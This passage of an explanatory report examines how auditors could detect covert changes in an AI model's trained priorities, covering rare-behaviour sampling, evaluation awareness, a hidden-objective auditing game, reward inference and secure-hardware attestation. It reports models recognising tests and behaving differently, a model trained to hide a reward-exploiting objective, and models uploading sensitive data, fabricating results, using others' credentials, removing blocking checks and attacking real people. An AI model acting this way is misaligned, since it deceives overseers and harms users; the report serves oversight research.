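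Breaking the results down by topic reveals the shift, but 50 prompts are barely enough to establish it. If the one prompt refused before is still refused afterwards, nine prompts have switched from answered to refused and none have switched back. By chance alone, nine switches would all go the same way about 0.4% of the time. That would be strong evidence if the auditor had planned to look only at this actor. But if the 1,000 prompts cover 20 topics, with 50 on each, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.25%, which the result narrowly misses. The auditor can then run a second test with 200 new questions about the actor to check the result. If each model's underlying refusal rate is the same as in the first test, the old model should refuse about 4 and the new one about 40.

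All this assumes that the auditor gave the actor a separate category. Covering 100 public figures, 10 kinds of request and 5 kinds of user, with 50 prompts for each combination, would take 250,000 prompts. Inserting each of the 100 names into the same 50 requests would take far fewer prompts, only 5,000. Some differences in how the model treats people may be justified, so the auditor should compare its treatment of each name with the previous version's.

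A prompt's wording can affect behaviour as much as its topic, as it did with Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's posts. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on how models' behaviour differs between tests and use, cites a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that scores on its sycophancy scale differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their prompts as questions. If a model scored 22% on both kinds of prompt before an update, and 10% on one and 34% on the other afterwards, the average score on a test with equal numbers of each would be 22% both times.

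### Too rare for the sample

If a behaviour occurs at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. An auditor who sees none can ask how high $p$ could be before that result would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the behaviour never appears in a test of 3,000 prompts, the auditor can sign a statement, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about one in a thousand for prompts like those in the test. The result does not support a claim that the model never does it.

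A test of about 3,000 prompts has about a 3% chance of detecting a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need about 300,000 prompts. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the behaviour would occur about 1,000 times daily.

With that many prompts, the judge's mistakes become a bigger problem than the cost of running the model. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would raise about 300 false alarms in 300,000 answers, against three expected real cases, so people would have to read the flagged answers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. An AI judge flagged some possible sabotage, but every flagged case reviewed by hand was a false alarm.

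Developers can look for rare behaviour in real conversations, which far outnumber the prompts in any test set. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports how often models reasoned about how somebody might be grading or overseeing them. After people checked the flagged cases, the rate was about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. This reasoning isn't harmful in itself, but a 3,000-prompt test would have about a three in four chance of missing a harmful behaviour that occurred in 0.01% of test prompts.

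A developer can also check a new model before release by having it respond from the same point in real conversations with the old model. OpenAI did this with coding tasks from its own employees before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. In about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 tasks would contain seven or eight cases. The rate was much higher than GPT-5.5's, so this method can reveal a change between models as well as a problem.

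Replaying old conversations still can't reveal behaviour that didn't arise in them. A preference that matters only during an election or a takeover bid could fail to show until one happens. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, which is one reason it uses AI auditors. Those auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Such a search can prove that a behaviour exists but can't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the auditors chose conditions that would bring it out.

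An auditor who knows which conversations to test needs far fewer of them. Suppose the one-in-100,000 behaviour happens only in a particular kind of conversation, which makes up one in 10,000 of all conversations. Within that kind, the model does it one time in ten, so an auditor who tried 30 such conversations would have about a 96% chance of seeing it. Training records are one way to find out which kind to try. For example, an auditor might find in the log that somebody added a batch of prompts about one company.

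### When the model recognizes the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It might then behave better than it would in real use. An auditor who measured only test behaviour could attest to priorities that the model doesn't apply with its users.

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report, that several properties on which human oversight relies are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the findings. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and neither proves that the model changed its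 behaviour. But an auditor cannot safely assume that such a model treats the test as ordinary work.

Training unrelated to safety can make a model recognize tests more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 through part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. During alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Two versions of a model can therefore differ in how often they recognize a test, which complicates comparisons between them.

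In one test that tempted o3 to falsify logs, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the end of that training and release, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Training against scheming cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, but OpenAI warned in September 2025 that the training may have made the model better at recognizing tests, so some of the improvement might not carry over to real use.

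Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of real sessions. What they thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, perhaps because they took the warnings for an attack.

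This can mislead an auditor comparing two versions of a model. Suppose each version always makes one of those two guesses and succeeds at those rates. If the old version guesses correctly half the time and the new version three-quarters of the time, their scores are 42% and 52%. The auditor would record a ten-point rise in caution, even though the two versions behave identically once they have made the same guess. The new version is only better at working out what the test is for.

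Hsu and Arnesen matched tests to real sessions only approximately, and six models are too few to show how general the pattern is. Models that did better in the test tended to do better in production, so OpenAI concludes that the test was still useful for comparing models. The measured rate was much less useful for estimating what users would see.

The best response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. Souly and colleagues built a simulated version of Claude Code and used it to run tasks taken from their own institute's use of the real tool. When asked to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still distinguish the researchers' sabotage tests from real use, partly because the tasks were unusual. A realistic setting can't make the tasks less unusual, because an AI company may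 never have asked a deployed model to help with such sensitive work.

Replaying real conversations avoids artificial tasks, but it can still leave clues that the model is being tested. When a model uses tools, other software has to imitate the tools' replies, and inconsistencies may reveal the test. Measuring behaviour in live use is better still, because signs of test recognition are much rarer there. *The Evaluation Differential* cites an analysis of models' internal activity that found such signs in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. This kind of analysis can also detect recognition that doesn't show in what the model writes.

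Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence when the model suspects a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who excused such behaviour because the model thought the situation was fake could therefore be excusing a real failure. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model recognizes the test. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognize tests more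 consistently than researchers believe, so it intends to keep other lines of argument alongside behavioural tests.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have already trained open-weight models to have secret loyalties that behaviour-only audits miss. An exercise at Anthropic, which used a different kind of hidden objective, shows in more detail what auditors gain from training records.

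In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models liked, even when users would not want it. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. It began exploiting the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general objective as well as a list of habits. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

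Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to what the model knew about reward models' errors and identify more than 90% of those errors. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

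| Team | Access | Researcher-hours before the key discovery | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Internal activity that led to the invented documents |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Odd behaviours, then internal activity that led to the documents |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Revealing answers, then searches of the training data |
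| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Not reached in more than 70 | Odd behaviours without the correct cause |

A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Team 1 looked at which features became active when the model read a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours. One of these features was also active on the invented documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million pieces of text in the main sample. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning for the same sentence could also have found the documents.

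The most useful comparison here is between Teams 3 and 4. Team 3 was allowed to use the weights but, like Team 4, only exchanged text with the model. In hundreds of answers, it found recurring mentions of reward models and a supposed Oxford study. It had also noticed an invented person's name in one training example, and it happened to find the documents by searching the data for that name. Marks and colleagues believe the team would have found them anyway, because it was about to search for "reward model" and "Oxford study".

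Team 4 came close. It noticed, for example, that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and could not rule out simpler explanations, such as that someone had trained each behaviour separately. The training data would have ruled out many of these explanations, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviours. The task was possible without the data, since the model would describe all 52 errors if someone asked it about the Oxford study by name, but Team 4 never learned of the study.

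An auditor looking for hidden changes in priority can use behaviour to notice that something is odd and records to explain it. The records that helped were training data, though, and a list of reward coefficients might have added very little. The reinforcement learning used one simulated reward model, so the list would probably have had a single uninformative entry. The definition of that reward model would have revealed far more, because it had to include the errors that the trained model was learning to exploit.

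Team 4's failure also doesn't mean that behavioural comparisons would fail. The rules restricted the use of other models, and the teams had no declared set of operating points to check against. An auditor with the earlier version of the model and a broad enough set of prompts could have noticed that chocolate appeared in far more recipes, which would have been enough to show a change even without finding the cause.

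Anthropic's summary of the exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), calls access to training data crucial but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The result alone is weak evidence, because even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also differed in size and background. The exercise may have been unrealistically easy for the teams with data, because a few documents spelled out the knowledge behind the behaviour. It may also have been unrealistically hard for Team 4, because the researchers had trained the model not to reveal its hidden objective.

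A replication supports part of the result. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents with a simpler method. After they trained it to resist questioning, automated interrogation almost never got it to mention reward models' errors. Two techniques that had sometimes exposed the original model's secret also failed. An internal feature did become active when the model exploited the errors, but no human teams took part, so Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether auditors would have noticed or understood the feature.

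Neither exercise tested a simple change in the balance between rewards. Such a change might leave no suspicious document for a team like Team 3 to find.

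## Can an auditor infer the reward from the trained model?

Changing the balance between rewards, if it has any effect, alters how likely the model is to give particular answers. An auditor can use those probabilities to estimate what training favoured and compare the estimate with the coefficients the developer declared. If the developer declared equal weights on helpfulness and harm, but the model's behaviour fits a harm weight three times as large, then either the declaration is wrong or something else in training differed from what the auditor was told.

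### Reading the reward from two models

This consistency check is exact in one idealized case, when training has reached the optimum given by the exponential formula derived earlier. Taking logarithms of that formula and rearranging gives

$$s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

where $s(y)$ is the weighted total score. An auditor who has both models can calculate the log-ratio for any answer. $Z$ is unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two of them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this rearrangement as the foundation of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

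In the comply-or-refuse example, the comparison gives a log-odds shift, meaning the change in the logarithm of the odds of complying. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model complies half the time. On one prompt, complying scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm. On another, it scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for harm. If the trained model complies 73% of the time on the first prompt and 27% on the second, the shifts are 1 and −1, so

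$$2w_H-w_M=1,\qquad w_H-2w_M=-1$$

and both weights must be 1. If it complies 27% and 0.7% of the time, the shifts are −1 and −5. The helpfulness weight is still 1, but the harm weight is 3.

One of these prompts would not be enough to determine both weights. A shift of 1 on the first prompt fits helpfulness and harm weights of 1 and 1, but it also fits 0.5 and 0, or 2 and 3. Adding a prompt on which complying scored 4 for helpfulness and 2 for harm wouldn't help, because its equation would be the first one doubled. The auditor needs prompts that combine helpfulness and harm in different proportions. If $\beta$ is unknown, the auditor can still find the ratio of the weights but not their sizes.

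With more prompts and components, the auditor can fit the weights by regression. They subtract each prompt's average from the log-ratios and the scores, which removes $Z$, and then find the weights that best predict the log-ratios from the scores.

The scores have to come from the reward models that the developer declared. If an insider swaps in a harm model whose scores are three times as large and leaves its coefficient at 1, an auditor who uses the declared harm model will infer a harm weight of 3. The auditor will therefore detect a change that a list of coefficients would not show.

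Access to probabilities also lets an auditor study answers that the model almost never gives. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model to prefer valid routes through a network of points over invalid ones. The valid route had the higher log-ratio in 99.3% of test pairs, although the model could not write a single valid route. An auditor could write an answer that favours a particular politician and check whether training made it more likely, instead of waiting for the model to produce one.

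### When the calculation gives the wrong weight

Real training violates the assumptions behind the formula. In every row of this table, the true helpfulness weight is 1, and the true harm weight is also 1 except in the last row, where it is 1.9.

| What happened | Shift on first prompt | Shift on second prompt | Inferred harm weight ÷ helpfulness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reached the optimum | 1 | −1 | 1 |
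| Training stopped halfway for both rewards | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| The model learned 80% of the helpfulness effect and 40% of the harm effect | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A later training stage made the model more cautious in general | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Somebody added a penalty of 3 for answering the second prompt | 1 | −4 | 1.5 |
| The developer used GRPO | 1.73 | −1.73 | 1 |

Stopping early distorts the auditor's inference unless the model has learned both rewards equally well, which is unlikely. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, a model learned much faster to write short answers than to solve maths problems. In the third row, uneven learning makes an honest developer look as though it had halved the harm weight.

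Later training stages make the estimate less accurate because the log-ratio between the released model and the original reference model adds up the effects of all the training in between. The auditor therefore needs copies of the model from immediately before and after the reinforcement learning stage. An auditor who has only the released model and an early version of it could raise the false alarm in the fourth row.

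The added penalty most resembles a secret loyalty. For example, the second prompt might ask for criticism of a company that somebody wants to protect. The two equations still have a solution, so the auditor gets plausible but wrong weights. A third prompt would expose the error. If complying with it scores 1 on both components, the inferred weights of 2 and 3 predict a shift of −1, but the real shift is 0. The auditor should therefore always use more prompts than there are weights to estimate, and check how far the best fit's predictions are from the measured shifts.

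But if none of the prompts concern the company, the fit will be perfect. The method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) deliberately limits the inferred reward to a small set of named features that the user chooses. This makes the result easy to read, but a reward for protecting the company would have no feature of its own unless the user included one.

With only two possible answers, GRPO's updates don't depend on how far apart their scores are, so any harm weight between 0.5 and 2 would produce the shifts in the last row. For weights above 2, the calculation returns a negative weight on helpfulness, which makes no sense. The distortion should be milder with many possible answers, but Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO does not in general combine the reward with the reference model according to the exponential formula. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, a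 paper on predicting training results, add that GRPO and DPO both discard the reward's overall scale, so even a good fit would recover only the ratios between the weights.

The wording of the test answers also matters. Razin and colleagues found that rewards based on log-ratios depend heavily on particular words, and usually performed worse than ordinary reward models when answers were paraphrased or translated. Raising the reward for one answer can even lower the reward for another with the same meaning. They studied models trained to judge answers, so the problem may be larger or smaller after reinforcement learning. An auditor should still average over many wordings of each answer.

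### Inferring the reward from answers alone

Outside auditors often can't see a model's probabilities, but they can try to infer its reward from behaviour alone using inverse reinforcement learning, a technique long used in robotics. For a language model, the auditor collects answers to the same prompts from before and after training and fits a scoring function that ranks the later answers higher.

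In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to be less toxic. Their maximum-margin method searches for a scoring function that separates the preferred answers from the others by the widest possible gap. The rewards inferred from the smaller model correctly classified 84% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic, and those from the larger model 89%.

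The researchers also retrained the original model on the inferred reward to check whether it would end up behaving the same way. In the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the real reward. The larger model's result is much less informative, because the real reward had reduced its toxicity only from 23.7% to 22.2%, a small change that was easy to match.

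A single inferred reward can look more certain than it is. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead calculated a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the answers. They split the data into five rounds and started each round from the previous round's posterior. They tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, mostly on toxicity but also on helpfulness. For the largest, a Llama model, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's answer than for the original model's in 77% of toxicity pairs and 73% of helpfulness pairs.

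A retraining check revealed a serious flaw in the reward inferred in the first round. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters, trained on that reward, learned to avoid toxic language by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real reward did.

An auditor can also use the posterior to judge when not to trust the estimate. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and measured how much each answer's score varied across the plausible rewards. When an answer to an altered prompt was paired with an answer to an unaltered one, the first answer's score varied more 86% to 88% of the time. An ordinary toxicity score distinguished the two kinds of answer little better than chance.

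In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, which they trained separately on five known reward models. For each prompt, they showed a smaller network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and taught it to pick out the trained model's answer. The network's learned scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real rewards. The lowest figure was for ArmoRM, which combines separate scores for different qualities and so most resembles what an auditor of reward coefficients would face. The method also needs a lot of data. In one test, cutting the number of training pairs from 50,000 to 5,000 reduced the correlation from 0.89 to 0.79.

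In the retraining check, GPT-4 chose the model trained on the inferred reward over the one trained on the real reward 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The models' output probabilities matched less well. In one comparison, the KL divergence from the model trained on the real reward was 0.046 for the untrained model and 0.024 for the retrained one, so training on the inferred reward had closed only about half the gap. An auditor who relied on a judge's overall preference could miss a substantial remaining difference between the models.

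Beigi and colleagues then broke the inferred reward into features that people could interpret, such as verbosity and stock refusals. They needed roughly 100 to 500 known examples of the bad behaviour to identify which features were causing it. An auditor looking for a hidden priority would usually have no such examples.

An auditor would most want to see an experiment that trains a model on two rewards with known weights and then tries to recover the weights. None of these three teams ran one, and Bou and colleagues leave audits of several objectives to future work. Recovering a reward that separates toxic answers from harmless ones is much easier than noticing that someone has cut a safety coefficient from 0.8 to 0.4.

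### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with unlimited data, different rewards can explain the same answers equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward at 60 points during fitting and compared eight versions that classified toxicity about equally well. Some gave toxic sentences very low scores, while others gave non-toxic sentences very high ones. They see this variety as a strength because each version might reflect a different human preference, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to compare the inferred reward with one declared number.

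Some of this variety is harmless, since adding a constant to a reward or rescaling it doesn't change which answers it prefers. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between rewards on a scale that ignores such differences, from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones. Its method concentrates on pairs of answers that the current estimate ranks wrongly or nearly ties, because these rule out more of the alternatives. The reward that predicts behaviour best isn't necessarily the closest to the real one. On a 410-million-parameter model, the version of the method that best distinguished preferred answers from the others was 0.82 away from the real reward, while a standard method that classified less accurately was 0.71 away.

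The retraining results were more encouraging. Toxicity fell to about 6% with a reward inferred by Patel and colleagues' method, compared with 9% for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the real reward. But the models had at most 410 million parameters, and Patel and colleagues warn that the inferred reward is specific to toxicity and may not capture the model's broader preferences.

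Bou and colleagues' posterior narrowed dramatically, which they present as evidence that they are reducing the ambiguity. But accuracy on pairs of answers did not improve: it was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five. With the type of model they use, more data can only narrow a properly fitted posterior, even when the model can't represent the real reward. An auditor could therefore become very confident in the wrong reward.

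Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments suggest a deeper reason for the ambiguity, which is that different rewards often change a model in similar ways. They trained 20 copies of a small model on 20 simple rewards for qualities such as formality, readability and varied vocabulary. The resulting changes in the models' probabilities varied along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. An auditor who works backwards from the model may therefore be unable to tell which reward it was trained on.

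### Retraining with altered weights

An auditor can also try several sets of reward coefficients and see which reproduce the model. They would start from the same reference model and use the developer's code, graders and prompts. They would train some copies with the declared coefficients and others with, say, half the harm coefficient, then compare both groups with the released model. This method doesn't rely on the exponential formula, so GRPO and early stopping aren't a problem if the auditor uses them too.

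The cost is modest for small models. Beigi and colleagues estimate 20 to 50 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model. But identical runs can give different results, so the auditor needs several for each set of reward weights. Suppose halving the harm weight lowers the refusal rate by two percentage points, and the rate's standard deviation across identical runs is also two points. The auditor would need about 16 runs with each set of weights for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 GPU-hours each, the 32 runs would take 1,600 GPU-hours, or $3,200 at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

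Even then, the auditor has only one released model to compare with the two groups. An auditor who knows both averages exactly and chooses the nearer one will be right only about 69% of the time, because individual runs vary as much as the averages differ. Measuring four independent behaviours that each moved by the same amount would raise this to about 84%. A retraining check therefore works best when the suspected change is large or affects many behaviours.

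Hamidieh and colleagues offer a way to test many weightings without a new training run for each. The auditor trains one model per reward component, all from the same reference model, and combines their probabilities:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{w_k}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the model trained only on component $k$, with a coefficient of 1. If every model reached its optimum, combining them this way would give exactly the model trained with weights $w_k$. In practice the models have to be combined one token at a time, which adds another approximation.

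Their predictions were good for average behaviour. For three mixtures of a correctness reward and a length reward on maths problems, they predicted the trained model's accuracy to within 1.3 percentage points and its response length to within 15 tokens. For three mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness, each prediction was closer to the trained model than the reference model was, but in the median case 58% of the reference model's KL divergence remained. They have not tested whether the method predicts rare failures, and they warn that a response missing from the sample could make a prediction badly wrong.

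Repeating the full training run of the largest models would be far too expensive for most auditors, so they would have to use a smaller model or a shorter run, and either can mislead. In Rombach and colleagues' flowchart experiments, extra weight on readability raised the readability score in one model and lowered it in another, so a coefficient's effect in a smaller model might even be in the opposite direction. A short run would exaggerate the effect of whichever reward the model learns fastest. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether a coefficient's effect is stable enough to extrapolate. Hamidieh and colleagues used language models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and have not yet explored larger models or longer training.

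## How can outsiders verify either statement without exposing trade secrets?

Retraining a model with altered reward coefficients requires the developer's code, graders and prompts, and most other checks on the coefficients need some of the same material. Developers guard this material because a competitor could copy it. A behavioural test requires less from the developer, but the auditor must keep the test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train on them. Cryptography and secure hardware can protect some of these secrets, though outside assessors still depend mostly on contracts and supervised access.

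### Committing to a configuration

A developer can fix its coefficients in advance without revealing them by publishing a cryptographic commitment. Before training starts, it writes the coefficients, the reward rule and the other settings into a file $m$, picks a long random number $r$, and publishes

$$c=H(m\,\|\,r)$$

Here $\|$ means joining the two end to end, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file, or find a different file with the same fingerprint. Later, the developer opens the commitment by giving $m$ and $r$ to an auditor, who recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

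The random number stops outsiders from guessing the file's contents. Without it, a file of five coefficients, each with 100 plausible values, would have 10 billion possible versions. A modern graphics card could hash all of them in seconds and find the match.

The developer can also hash each setting separately, with its own random number, and publish a hash of the whole list. It can then show the auditor the reward coefficients while keeping the learning rate secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) uses fingerprints in a similar way for a funding agency that scores applications with AI. Outsiders can check that the agency used the declared scoring rubric without reading it. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a safety grader's rubric stayed the same between two training runs. But if the fingerprint has changed, somebody may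 have fixed a typo or told the grader to protect the company, and the auditor has to read the rubric to find out which.

A developer could still commit to ten files and open whichever suits it. To prevent this, every training run needs its own public number and exactly one commitment, made before the run begins.

### From the file to the run

An opened commitment proves that the developer had a certain file at a certain time, but not that the training software used it. An engineer could start the run with a command that overrides the file's safety coefficient of 0.8 with 0.4, and the unchanged file would still match its fingerprint.

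Run logs narrow this gap. The training software can record the weights it applied at every step and include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If the developer publishes the latest hash every hour, later changes to old entries will make the log inconsistent with the published hashes. But a developer could program the software to log a weight of 0.8 while applying 0.4. Recalculating the total rewards for a sample of scored answers would expose this, provided those totals were the ones used in training.

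To check that too, an auditor could replay part of the training. Suppose the developer commits to a saved copy of the model every 100 steps of a 2,000-step run. Afterwards the auditor picks one of the 20 segments at random, starts from its first copy, applies the recorded answers and the declared rule, and checks that the result approximately matches the next copy. The match won't be exact because arithmetic across many chips varies slightly. If someone halved a coefficient for the whole run, any segment could reveal it. If they halved it in only one segment, an auditor who replayed three would have a 15% chance of picking that one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list "proof of training" among the evidence for a level of audit that they thought very difficult at the time.

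Letting auditors into the company is less elegant but gives them more to work with. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, describes three kinds of access. Auditors can test saved copies of the model from different points in training, inspect the training inputs, including reward models and scored answers, or review the developer's record of its own interventions, which shows what staff noticed during training and what they changed in response. This record could be especially useful for detecting covert re-prioritization. A configuration log may show when a weight fell, but an intervention record should also give the reason, which the auditor can check against what was happening in the run.

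Apollo Research suggests that a developer could limit the exposure by sharing only the training data used between two neighbouring copies of the model whose behaviour differs sharply. The developer could also run the auditor's grading prompts on the data and return the scores, though the auditor would almost certainly need to see some raw data to write good prompts.

### Running a test inside secure hardware

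For behavioural results, a trusted execution environment, or enclave, can protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
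2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement containing the key and a fingerprint of the image.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and the fingerprint. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's files.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result. It signs a record that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring code, and publishes the record in a public log.
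5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads it and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops. Otherwise the customer gets an answer, along with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

According to Bicakci, a customer or auditor who receives such a record has to check that the signature traces back to the hardware maker, that the software fingerprint matches a trusted list, and that the record includes a fresh number they supplied. The fresh number prevents anyone from reusing an old record.

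Schnabl and colleagues report that inference in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary CPU and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. The second figure looks like a mistake. Their prices per 100,000 tokens are $5.80 for the enclave, $2.61 for an ordinary CPU and $0.12 for a GPU, so the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary CPU's price to the GPU's.

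Model size is a bigger obstacle than money. Testing 2,200 prompts with 300-token answers would cost about $38 and take about four days in the enclave, compared with 80 cents and an hour on the GPU. But the prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of the leading companies. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times, but they noted that the technology didn't yet work across several GPUs, which the largest models need. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried mutually protected tests on Nvidia's secure GPUs, so far only with small, non-production systems.

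### What the signature leaves open

The signature proves that a particular model got a particular result on a particular test. It doesn't show that the questions were any good, that the judge was accurate or that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

Attestation also doesn't make a result precise, because an enclave would sign whichever number a run produced. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model in three set-ups, with 500 prompts per benchmark. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and its rate of toxic answers was 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7%. They attribute these differences to random sampling of answers.

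Compression adds another uncertainty, because an enclave can certify that it made the small model from the full one but not that the two behave alike. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the same general-knowledge questions, partly because it could also take longer inputs. An auditor attesting to a refusal rate within two percentage points would have to test the version that customers use.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype is Amazon. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the test on hardware from several makers lets each party choose which signature to believe, but it adds places where the model or the questions could leak.

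### Why not prove it mathematically?

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a hardware maker. The developer would run the test and produce a mathematical proof that the result came from the committed model. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model's weights or repeating the test.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. The software has to turn every arithmetic step into equations it can prove, and some common steps, such as the exponentials in a language model's attention mechanism, are hard to convert. A standard model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token. For the test of 2,200 prompts, the proof would have to cover about 46 quadrillion multiplications. Bicakci judged in April 2026 that this still took too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

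Even with faster software, the developer would see the auditor's questions, because whoever produces the proof normally needs the inputs. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer.

Proofs about a few committed numbers take little computation. A developer could prove that this quarter's safety coefficient is at least as high as last quarter's without revealing either. But the proof would still be valid if someone had replaced the safety grader in the meantime.

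### Is it the model that customers use?

Most customers don't access a model through an enclave that checks its fingerprint, so an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface has to trust the developer to serve the same model to everyone else.

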